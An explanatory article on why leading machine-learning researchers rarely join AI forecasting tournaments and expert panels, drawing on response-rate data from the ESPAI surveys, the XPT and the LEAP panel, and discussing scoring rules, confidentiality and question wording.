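# Recruiting Top Machine-Learning Experts into Forecasting Tournaments

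## What is a forecasting tournament, and who counts as a top machine-learning expert?

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for defined questions and receive scores once the answers are known. The best-known series took place in the early 2010s, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, had teams of volunteers forecast geopolitical events. Researchers have since used similar methods to forecast how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve, how widely people will use it, and whether it could cause a catastrophe. For these questions, organisers want forecasts from the people who build the technology, especially leading researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, but most of the researchers they approach decline.

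### Question, probability, score, aggregate

A tournament starts from a question with resolution criteria, the rules by which organisers will later decide the answer. These rules are hard to write for a term like "artificial general intelligence", which people use in many senses. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, defines it as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's own panel judges whether a system meets that standard, and forecasters estimate the chance that more than half the panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

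A forecast of what a panel will say about an event is easy to mistake for a forecast of the event itself. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error of this kind in the presentation of a question about the pace of AI progress, and the institute revised both the post and the underlying report.

Small changes in wording can also change answers a lot. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should have been close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupation question followed several others about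 particular jobs, which may have changed how people thought about it.

Once the question is fixed, the participant states a probability and the organisers score it. For a yes-or-no question a common formula is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70% chance. Their expected score depends on what they say:

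| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at a true belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and any other answer has a worse one. In general, if a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

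A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. It gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Many reasonable-looking formulas don't do this. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and the outcome, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so they would do better to exaggerate.

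Proper scoring is a fairly weak incentive, though. Saying 80% while believing 70% worsens the expected score by only 0.01, so the score alone gives forecasters little reason to spend an extra hour deciding between the two. It also rewards honesty only for people who care about their expected score. In a contest that pays only first place, a bold forecast that turns out right can beat many careful ones, so a participant who wants to win may give bolder forecasts than they believe.

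Finally, organisers combine the individual forecasts into an aggregate, often the median. Because errors in different directions partly cancel, the aggregate tends to be more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked experts whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. If the answer is yes, forecasts of 81%, 60% and 30% score about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49 respectively. Some tournaments also enter the aggregate as a competitor. Metaculus (2026), an online forecasting platform, is running a cup from August 2026 to January 2027 in which the prize pool grows if the community's combined prediction beats a guest forecaster.

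A "superforecaster" is someone whose scores over many questions in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, show very high accuracy. Murphy and colleagues apply the word to people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of IARPA's tournament, or whom the company Good Judgment Inc. later selected for their results on its public forecasting site. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the 60 superforecasters on the institute's AI panel earned the title on geopolitical questions. They were not selected for their knowledge of machine learning.

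### Tournaments, surveys and panels

Expert surveys and expert panels also collect probabilities from experts, but they are not tournaments. An expert survey is a one-time questionnaire for specialists, usually without scoring. An expert panel is a group of specialists who answer repeated rounds of questions over months or years. For a busy researcher, these formats differ mainly in how much time they take, and the three exercises that supply most of the evidence on recruitment take very different amounts of time.

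AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in the previous year at any of six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 replied. The questions covered when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, when it would reach human-level performance, and how likely it was to lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents answered some questions with a probability, some with a year and others with a choice from a scale, and nobody scores these answers. To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave each person a random subset of the questions, and they estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes.

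The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) demanded far more of its participants. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI and others in nuclear war, biological threats and related dangers. They estimated the chance that such dangers would kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly all of it, by dates as late as 2100. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams in which experts and superforecasters read one another's arguments and tried to change one another's minds. Because outcomes as far off as 2100 could not be scored in time, the organisers rewarded people on the distant questions for predicting what other forecasters would say.

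The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute launched in June 2025, is between a survey and a tournament. Panelists answer five or six questions in each round, or "wave", and write out their reasons. As in a tournament, the institute scores the forecasts with proper scoring rules and awards prizes for accuracy, but it also pays for each completed survey. In the first three waves, 339 experts took part, alongside the superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, on the possible benefits of AI, which followed a wave on catastrophes, authoritarianism and cybercrime.

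Murphy and colleagues tell experts to expect each wave to take 30 to 40 minutes. The median expert spent 44 minutes, compared with 90 for superforecasters and 29 for the public. These figures are probably too low, because the timer stops when a person leaves the survey page to look something up. The institute intends to continue for at least three years. At twelve waves a year and 44 minutes a wave, an expert would spend about 26 hours over three years, roughly a hundred times what Grace and colleagues ask for. The waves have come a little more slowly than that, and the eighth closed on 11 May 2026, eleven months after the launch.

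### Rival meanings of "top expert"

ESPAI counts anyone with one paper at one of the six venues as an expert, whether a student or a famous professor. In 2023, that rule produced about 21,800 names. LEAP's original sampling frame, the list of people who could be invited, had 454 in its computer-science part. Both projects report the views of AI experts, but the institute wanted prominent ones, so it used several tests of prominence at once. Four of them matter most for machine learning.

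| Test | How Murphy and colleagues applied it | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | The 200 most-cited authors of AI and computer-vision papers since 2012, plus 100 early- and mid-career authors, ranked with an adjustment for the age of their papers | Established academics, with Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon among the leading sources |
| Conference papers | First authors of the papers that reviewers rated highest at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the field's main conferences | Younger researchers |
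| Work on frontier models | Core contributors to the newest models from leading companies, which the institute ranked by computing power and by performance | Company staff, provided the employer publishes their names |
| Public prominence | The 173 people on TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI for 2023 and 2024 | Well-known figures, not all of them researchers |

These tests overlap only slightly. Of the 76 computer scientists who joined the panel, 23 had a top-rated paper at NeurIPS or ICLR in recent years, and only 10 were among the 200 most-cited authors in AI. Twelve of the 339 experts came from the TIME lists. The median computer scientist on the panel has about 7,100 citations, while the median person the institute found through its citation search has nearly 138,000.

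Each test also has its own limitations. Citations take years to build up, so they reflect a person's influence over the past decade more than their current work. Citation counts also depend on how a database defines the field. The institute's search included machine learning for mineral prospecting, earthquake warning and solar-radiation forecasting, and a leader in one of these areas may have no special knowledge of large language models. Reviewers' ratings identify newer researchers, but only those who submit papers to conferences. Contributor lists come closest to identifying the people who build the most capable systems, but some companies name too few people to fill the institute's quotas. A researcher who is central to a major model could still be missing from all of these lists.

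A professor whom the institute found through citations may since have joined an AI company, in which case Murphy and colleagues count that person under industry. So a claim about what "academics" or "industry researchers" believe can depend on whether the analyst groups people by how they were found or by where they work now.

LEAP's expert panel includes computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists, and the institute gives each of the four groups a quarter of the weight in its overall results. Half the weight in a "median expert" forecast therefore comes from people recruited for their knowledge of economics or policy. This is sensible for questions about jobs or regulation, but the overall figure is not the view of top machine-learning researchers. Readers who want that view have to look at the separate results for each group.

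### Why organisers want them

The obvious reason to recruit machine-learning experts is their technical knowledge. Grace and colleagues argue that researchers' familiarity with AI and its progress so far positions them well to make educated guesses about its future. They also acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, have no known unusual skill at forecasting, and that much of what determines AI's impact is not technical.

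Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, may have a further advantage because they work with systems before the public sees them. How much this improves their forecasts mostly has to be inferred, but LEAP's eighth wave suggests that it could matter. Panelists predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that any AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. When the wave opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the increase that the median expert expected by December had already happened. Anthropic employees who had used the model would have had better grounds than most panelists to expect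 this.

A broader comparison had a similar result. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it by more than AI experts had, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Inside knowledge would explain these differences, but so would optimism, which company leaders have commercial reasons to express and which looks like insight when progress is fast.

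Credibility is another consideration, and it has little to do with accuracy. Murphy and colleagues say they seek the experts "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult". In their first three waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, so a panel of superforecasters alone would have produced similar numbers on many questions. But a government office that has never heard of superforecasters may take the same number more seriously from a well-known professor. An organiser who mainly wants to persuade such an office therefore has good reason to recruit famous experts, while one who wants early knowledge of unreleased systems would do better with engineers who are little known outside their company.

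## How many leading researchers take part when asked?

About one in seven AI researchers who received an invitation to the 2023 ESPAI survey answered it, and about one in thirteen experts on LEAP's lists joined the panel. In both, company staff took part much less often than academics. Famous researchers probably take part less often too, but the evidence is weaker.

### The AI Impacts surveys

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 of the roughly 21,800 authors on their list. Of these addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459 that worked. The 2,778 people who responded were 15% of those with working addresses, or 13% of the original list.

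Most of the people who did not respond never saw a question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, only around 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, which implies that about 3,300 people opened the survey, or 18% of those with working addresses. The rest ignored, missed or rejected an email that described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2022, AI Impacts' first invitations had response rates of 8 to 9% whichever logo they carried, compared with about 17% after several reminders. Roughly half of the eventual respondents had therefore not answered at first, so not responding is poor evidence that a researcher has thought about forecasting and decided against it.

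The response rate seems to have fallen slightly over the years. AI Impacts puts the 2016 rate, from 352 respondents, somewhat above the later ones. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues report 17% for 2022, when 738 people responded, and 15% for 2023. But only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023, so the rate for finished surveys rose from about 12% to about 14%.

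The 2024 edition had 1,580 respondents, down from 2,778 in 2023, although AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. AI Impacts refers to "tens of thousands" of people in its account of the 2024 mailing. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was below 8%, about half that of the year before. This is only a rough bound because the phrase is imprecise.

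### Who answers less often

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, using public information to estimate each person's gender, region, citations, career stage and type of employer. Dividing a group's share of respondents by its share of everyone invited gives its response rate relative to the average. For example, if industry staff made up 20% of those invited but only 12% of respondents, they would have responded at 60% of the average rate. The actual figure for industry staff was 61%. The last column below multiplies each group's relative rate by the overall response rate of 15%.

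| Group | Likelihood of responding, relative to the average | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited | 100% | 15% |
| People in Asia | 84% | 13% |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10% |
| Women | 66% | 10% |
| People working in industry | 61% | 9% |

These estimates are rough. Only about one in ten people in the samples were women, so the figure for women depends on a few dozen people. The samples are also too small to estimate the effects of combined traits reliably. If the effects of citations and industry employment multiplied, a highly cited researcher at a company would respond about 42% as often as average, or about 6% of the time. That is a guess, and the two effects could easily overlap.

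Grace and colleagues write in the abstract of the journal version that most groups responded at similar rates. This is a fair summary for someone who wants the opinion of the field as a whole, but it is less reassuring for an organiser who wants leading researchers and company staff, two of the groups with the largest shortfalls.

### Other surveys of AI researchers

A response rate of 15% is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 online surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. They also cite a survey of life scientists that reached 15.7%.

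Surveys of AI researchers have had both higher and lower response rates. Grace and colleagues give figures for two of them: a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of people who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and a survey by Michael and colleagues (2022) of researchers who work on language. A more recent and much larger survey is *Visions, Values, Voices* (2025), by O'Donovan, Gurakan, Wu and colleagues. AI Impacts reports that it had a 4% response rate and was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI, which implies about 4,250 respondents and roughly 100,000 invitations.

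| Survey | People approached | Respondents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | about 100,000 | about 4,250 | 4% |

Field's survey of AI experts in 2025 falls in the middle, at about 10%.

These rates do not all use the same denominator. Michael and colleagues' figure of 6,323 is the number of people they wanted to reach, while the 2023 ESPAI figure excludes addresses that failed. The 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues comes from Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI and was defending its methods against criticism at the time. She describes the two surveys' recruitment methods as similar, but the difference in rates is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the roughly 100,000 invitations reached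 anyone.

### The LEAP panel

LEAP's organisers wanted a more select group than ESPAI's and asked for much more of its time, so one would expect a lower participation rate. Murphy and colleagues count anyone who completed at least one survey as a participant. When their first lists yielded too few people, they added more names, nearly tripling the industry list.

| Field | Names on the first list | Names on the full list | Participants | Participants as a share of the full list |
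|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Murphy and colleagues elsewhere report 339 experts, 59 more than the total of 280 here. Referrals are the most likely explanation. The institute asked each person it invited to name two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This led to 172 more invitations, which are not included in the table's lists. If all 59 were referrals, about a third of the people referred joined, several times the rate for everyone else. With referrals included, 339 of 4,185 people took part, or 8.1%, compared with about 7% without them.

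A second discrepancy affects the figure for industry. In the main text, Murphy and colleagues say that they classify people at this point by the list on which the institute found them. But in their appendix, they describe the same four shares of participants (22%, 24%, 20% and 34%) as the shares after the institute had reassigned people to their current type of employer. If the appendix is right, some of the 57 industry participants are researchers whom the institute approached as academics, and the rate among people it approached as company staff would be lower than 3.5%.

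The lists may explain part of the industry shortfall. The institute took many of its industry names from Crunchbase, a database of companies, choosing technical staff at random from the AI firms that had raised the most money. These people are not necessarily leading researchers, and some may have left their companies or never read the message. ESPAI's rate excludes failed addresses, while LEAP's lists count names. Crunchbase also had no contact details for staff at three of the ten best-funded companies and seven of the next twenty. The institute wanted 550 people from this source but could find only 370, so many company researchers were missing from the list before invitations went out.

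Even so, the institute's comparison of invitees with participants shows a similar pattern. Staff of the ten companies behind the 20 AI models trained with the most computing power made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded to the first wave. By the same calculation as for ESPAI, they took part at 8/18, or 44%, of the average rate, compared with ESPAI's 61% for everyone in industry. The two projects built their lists differently and asked for very different amounts of work, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that company researchers are harder to recruit, and that those at the leading companies may be the hardest.

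Few of the panel's members work at frontier labs. Of the 76 experts whom Murphy and colleagues finally classify under industry, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Several panel members also skip certain questions because they have inside information. Fewer frontier-lab staff can therefore contribute to a particular forecast than the membership figures suggest, and the questions they skip may be the ones they know most about.

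The other two groups that LEAP recruited were much more willing to take part. The institute invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 (90%) took part. It first invited about 2,600 members of the public, later added more, and ended up with about 1,400, or roughly half. Both groups were easier to recruit because the superforecasters had chosen to enter forecasting competitions before and the public participants came largely from the institute's earlier projects. The economists are a better comparison for the machine-learning academics, and they joined at the same rate of 8.5%. Low participation seems to be normal when organisers write to busy professors, whatever their field.

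The panel is meant to run for years, so experts also have to keep taking part after they join. The number who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% between the second and third. Since 339 experts took part at least once, at most about 250 can have completed the third wave. The second drop was 4.7% among computer scientists, 5.3% in industry, 7.2% among policy specialists and 1.7% among economists. Most of the loss came early, which suggests that some experts tried one survey and decided not to continue.

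### Do the most prominent researchers decline more often?

The two projects seem to disagree about whether fame affects participation. Grace and colleagues found that people with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, while Murphy and colleagues report no clear difference in prominence between the people they invited and those who joined. As evidence, they report that among the most-cited computer scientists, respondents averaged 120,000 citations and those invited averaged 148,000.

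The findings are compatible because they compare different groups. ESPAI's invitation list included students with a single paper, and well-cited authors on that list responded less often than average. Everyone in LEAP's comparison is at the top of the field and would count as highly cited in ESPAI, so it can show whether extremely famous researchers join less often than very famous ones, but not how either group compares with ordinary researchers.

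One person can also change LEAP's averages substantially. With only ten of the 200 most-cited authors on the panel, someone with 400,000 citations adds 40,000 to the average, more than the gap between respondents and invitees. That gap is small, but it is in the direction expected from ESPAI's results.

Groups within LEAP can also be roughly compared. Those ten authors are 5% of the 200, and the 12 panelists from the TIME lists are 7% of the people listed. The sampling rules that Murphy and colleagues describe imply that the institute approached about 170 authors of top-rated conference papers. The panel includes 23 computer scientists with such papers, which would be a rate of about 14%.

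The conference authors, who are mostly younger, therefore seem to have joined more than twice as often as the most-cited authors. But the figures for both groups include only people the institute now classes as computer scientists. A member of the top 200 who has moved to a company would be counted under industry, so 5% is a minimum. Some of the 23 may also have reached the panel by another route. The TIME lists include policy specialists, who were the most willing of the four groups to join, so the scientists on those lists may have been less willing than the overall figure suggests.

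Respondents to LEAP's first wave were also slightly younger and less experienced than the people invited. On average, they were 37 years old with 12 years of experience, while invitees were 40 with 14 years. Half of respondents had more than ten years in their field, compared with 56% of invitees. Unlike in ESPAI, women were about as likely to respond as men, who made up 77% of invitees and 78% of respondents.

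Prominence seems to lower participation, but probably by less than working for a leading AI company does. Most of the evidence comes from ESPAI, whose threshold of 1,000 citations is low. The numbers are too small to give a reliable participation rate for the few hundred best-known people in machine learning.

### Who is more likely to join

People with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good with given resources, took part in LEAP at twice the average rate, making up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. Many members of the movement work on risks from AI. Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly, counting anyone who works on AI safety, whose employer has received EA funding, or who endorses the movement or describes themselves as close to it.

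The true difference in willingness may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. The institute can ask people who enrol whether they identify with EA, but must rely on public information for everyone else, so it is more likely to miss EA ties among those who declined. The respondents may also include people from outside the original lists, such as referrals and staff of the research organisation Epoch AI, whom the institute invited but left out of its calculation of the invited group. If many of them had EA ties, they would raise the EA share of respondents but not the calculated share of invitees. These details are unlikely to explain a doubling, but the factor of two is approximate.

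ESPAI has no comparable figure. AI Impacts thinks researchers who work on catastrophic risks from AI are probably more likely to respond, and a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But these researchers are a small part of a field in which thousands publish each year. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. The limit isn't strict, because someone who works in the area could choose a more modest answer, but it suggests that safety researchers were a small minority of respondents.

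The XPT's organisers chose 80 experts from hundreds of volunteers, so there is no response rate to compare with the others. A researcher with no interest in the subject would have had little reason to volunteer for months of argument about human extinction. About 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup. LEAP's 28% is not directly comparable, because it counts experts whose employers have EA funding, but both figures are high for groups that are supposed to represent expert opinion.

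The organisers counted 32 of the 80 as experts in AI, but one participant later wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Both accounts could be accurate. He would have known the experts on his own team much better than the others, and a person can specialise in AI risk or AI policy without having trained a large model. Neither this one participant's impression nor the figure of 32 shows how many machine-learning researchers took part, so the XPT's "AI experts" can't be assumed to be a sample of the people who build AI systems.

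## Why do leading researchers decline?

Organisers have seldom asked researchers why they decline, and people who ignore an invitation rarely publish their reasons. The most direct evidence comes from the 2024 ESPAI, when AI Impacts gave people a link to explain quickly why they did not want to take part. Of the tens of thousands of researchers invited, 12 answered.

Two of the 12 said that they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Their worries were that it would help campaigns to slow AI down, and that long-term risks would crowd out "systemic problems". Two out of 12 is 17%, but with so few answers the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 48%, even if the 12 were a random sample of those who declined. They probably weren't, because someone with an objection has more reason to click on such a link than someone who is just busy. AI Impacts took these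 answers to suggest that opinions might explain about 10% of refusals, though it doubts that the share is that high.

Even an answer like "I don't have time" is hard to interpret, because it can depend on a researcher's opinion of the subject as well as her schedule. Suppose two researchers are equally busy, but one thinks AI could be dangerous and the other finds the idea silly. The first makes time for the survey, and the second truthfully replies that she has none. Without her, the results overrepresent researchers who are worried about AI. AI Impacts gives this as a reason for caution about its own 12 answers.

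Explanations for why leading researchers decline have to be tested indirectly, by looking at who drops out, when, and where they work. There is some evidence that lack of time, confidentiality and doubts about the exercise each play a part.

### Time and effort

Making a careful forecast can take much longer than answering an ordinary survey question. One XPT participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Reading up on an unfamiliar field and writing notes that others could follow both took time. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. The team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and the participant gradually lost interest and did less than planned.

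Another participant described a similar decline in effort across the tournament. By the time superforecasters and experts began to exchange arguments, they had been working for months, and the organisers no longer required them to post in the forum. This participant thought the decline in effort was one reason the two groups failed to persuade each other, though not the main one.

These recollections come from a few volunteers, who may have been superforecasters rather than machine-learning researchers. They show how a long tournament can wear down participants, but not why others never joined.

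Murphy and colleagues list the time and mental effort of forecasting among the five main problems for research of this kind. To make the work easier, LEAP's organisers give panelists background information and past data for each question. The work is still substantial. Experts wrote an average of 92 words to explain each forecast and spent a median of 44 minutes on each wave, compared with a target of 10 to 15 minutes for the Pew Research Center's main panel of the American public.

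Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell 23% after the first wave, but the published headcounts imply a drop of at most 18%. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a summary of the second wave, covers 277 experts. A 23% drop to 277 would mean that about 360 experts completed the first wave, but only 339 completed at least one of the first three waves. The two sources may treat unfinished surveys differently.

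Holidays may have kept some academics away from the second wave, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, but completions did not recover in the third. The people who left had just found out how much work a wave involved, so effort is a natural explanation. They had also just seen the questions, and may have found them uninteresting or badly written.

Most of the experts who began the panel were still answering nine months later, so 44 minutes a month was manageable for them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and the eighth, which closed in May 2026. At most 60 of them were superforecasters, so at least 204 were experts, or at least 60% of the experts who had completed the first wave.

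The usual obstacle may be that busy people give little attention to unsolicited email, however small the request. The time required seems to matter less. Over three years, LEAP asks for roughly a hundred times as much of an expert's time as ESPAI does, but its participation rate is still about half as high, 8% against 15%. The comparison is rough, because LEAP's invitees are more prominent, the institute pays them more in total, and it counts anyone who completes a single survey as a participant. Even so, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached did not take its 16-minute survey, and most never opened it.

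### Confidential information

Staff at frontier labs have another reason to decline: an honest forecast can reveal a secret. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a company's next model will pass a certain test by December, and an engineer at the company has already seen it pass. Her honest answer is close to 100%. If she gives it, anyone who sees her forecast and knows where she works can guess the reason. If she says 30% to avoid suspicion, she misleads the organisers and gets a worse Brier score, 0.49 instead of nearly zero. A proper scoring rule rewards people for using everything they know, which her employer may forbid, so the simplest solution is to skip the question.

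Several LEAP panelists skip questions because they have inside information. Murphy and colleagues mention this when they explain how they remove careless participants. They exclude people who average less than 15 minutes per survey only if their written explanations also average fewer than ten words, because a test based on speed alone would be unfair to panelists who finish quickly after skipping such questions. They do not say how many panelists do this or which questions they skip. Confidentiality clearly stops some people from answering some questions, but there is no comparable evidence on how many refuse to join the panel because of it.

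Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, drew more attention to companies' rules on inside information in 2026. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes how platforms such as Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information, on the theory that their bets make market prices more informative, but employers have been less enthusiastic. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a WIRED report that OpenAI dismissed someone for using confidential company information in connection with such markets. OpenAI did not reveal the person's name or trades. A spokesperson said its policies forbid employees to use confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets.

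In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the office alleges that he used confidential data from an internal tool to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket in late 2025. The case concerns bets on Google's own data, not forecasts of AI progress. Other companies are also tightening their rules. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) covers new limits that Apple disclosed in a November filing.

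None of these cases involved a survey or an expert panel, and giving a probability is very different from betting on it. But LEAP awards prizes for accuracy, so an OpenAI employee who won one with the help of internal test results could be using confidential information for personal gain, even though no market was involved. ESPAI carries less of this risk because nobody scores the answers. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow could ask the company's lawyers, but ignoring the invitation is easier. The rules plausibly lead some employees to do so, though there are no figures on how often this happens.

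A stock-market listing is another reason for caution, because information about a new model may then affect the company's share price. Before Anthropic listed in November 2026, 茄子 (2026), in *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票*, relayed a report by The Information that the company was considering requiring employees to sell shares through plans that fixed the amount, timing and price in advance. Companies usually reserve these plans for executives, directors and some finance and legal staff. According to one source, Anthropic wanted to extend them so that employees could keep sharing information freely with one another after the listing.

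As of the July report, Anthropic had not settled on the plan. It concerned share sales and would not have limited what employees could say in public or tell a forecasting project. But it suggests that the company expected ordinary employees to have information valuable to investors. A cautious employee might hesitate to enter forecasts based on such information into an outside database.

If confidentiality were a major reason for declining, participation should be especially low at the companies with the most to hide. The available figures fit this prediction loosely. Relative to each project's average, staff at the leading AI companies joined LEAP at a lower rate than people in industry as a whole answered ESPAI. In LEAP's second wave, 57 of the panel's 76 industry experts (75%) took part, compared with 82% to 88% in the other groups. These groups are small, so the difference in the second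 wave could be due to chance.

But ESPAI's results suggest that confidentiality isn't the whole explanation. Company researchers responded much less often than average, even though estimating when a robot will be able to fold laundry reveals few trade secrets. Some may have moved to a company and stopped checking email at the university address on their old papers. Payments that attract a student may also matter less to someone on an AI company's salary.

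### Doubts about the exercise

Some researchers object to forecasting tournaments themselves. They may think that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities they are asked to give, that the questions are badly written, or that the sponsors want a particular answer.

There is some evidence for the first objection. AI Impacts says one of the main weaknesses of its own survey is that experts' answers change with the wording of the question. For example, the forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations" were 69 years apart. It also discusses a result from Karger and colleagues (2023), who gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of human extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when they asked in another way. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, researchers have found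 this effect only once, and that someone who means a tiny probability would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than the 5% its respondents typically give. This is a reasonable defence of the 5% figure, but it will probably not reassure someone who already doubts that people can put numbers on such events.

AI Impacts' broader reply is that "policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future". A government that chooses between speeding up a technology and regulating it is already guessing about benefits and harms. AI Impacts argues that when there are no trustworthy models, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guesses. It adds that even unreliable forecasts can correct a false impression, such as the belief that nobody working in AI worries about extinction.

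These are good reasons for a policymaker to want researchers' estimates, but weaker reasons for a researcher to provide one. She can accept that governments have to guess and still believe that her number would look more precise than it is. AI Impacts describes the forecasts as rough estimates and thinks that further analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact figures. A researcher may reasonably doubt that newspapers will include this warning when they quote her number.

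The dispute over LEAP's scenarios for AI progress illustrates the second objection, that the questions are badly written. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened by the end of 2030, when the panel would make that choice. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. When the institute published the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the experts had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

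Another forum user, titotal, took up the argument and used an example to show how much the difference can matter. In a version of that example, a forecaster believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it does not. The average share of votes she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Because the institute scores this kind of answer by its squared error, 36% is also her best answer. With the same assumptions about the panel, someone who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

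Few panelists are likely to have done this calculation. titotal suspects that many gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted to having misread the question. If panelists answered different questions, nobody can tell what the average means. Murphy and colleagues had a similar problem in the third wave and dropped a question about AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

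The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its text later that month and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. Ezra Karger, the LEAP paper's corresponding author, defended the question's design. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the institute would have no agreed answer for scoring a direct forecast, but it can count the panel's votes. He also argued that the format separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from their forecast of what other experts will say.

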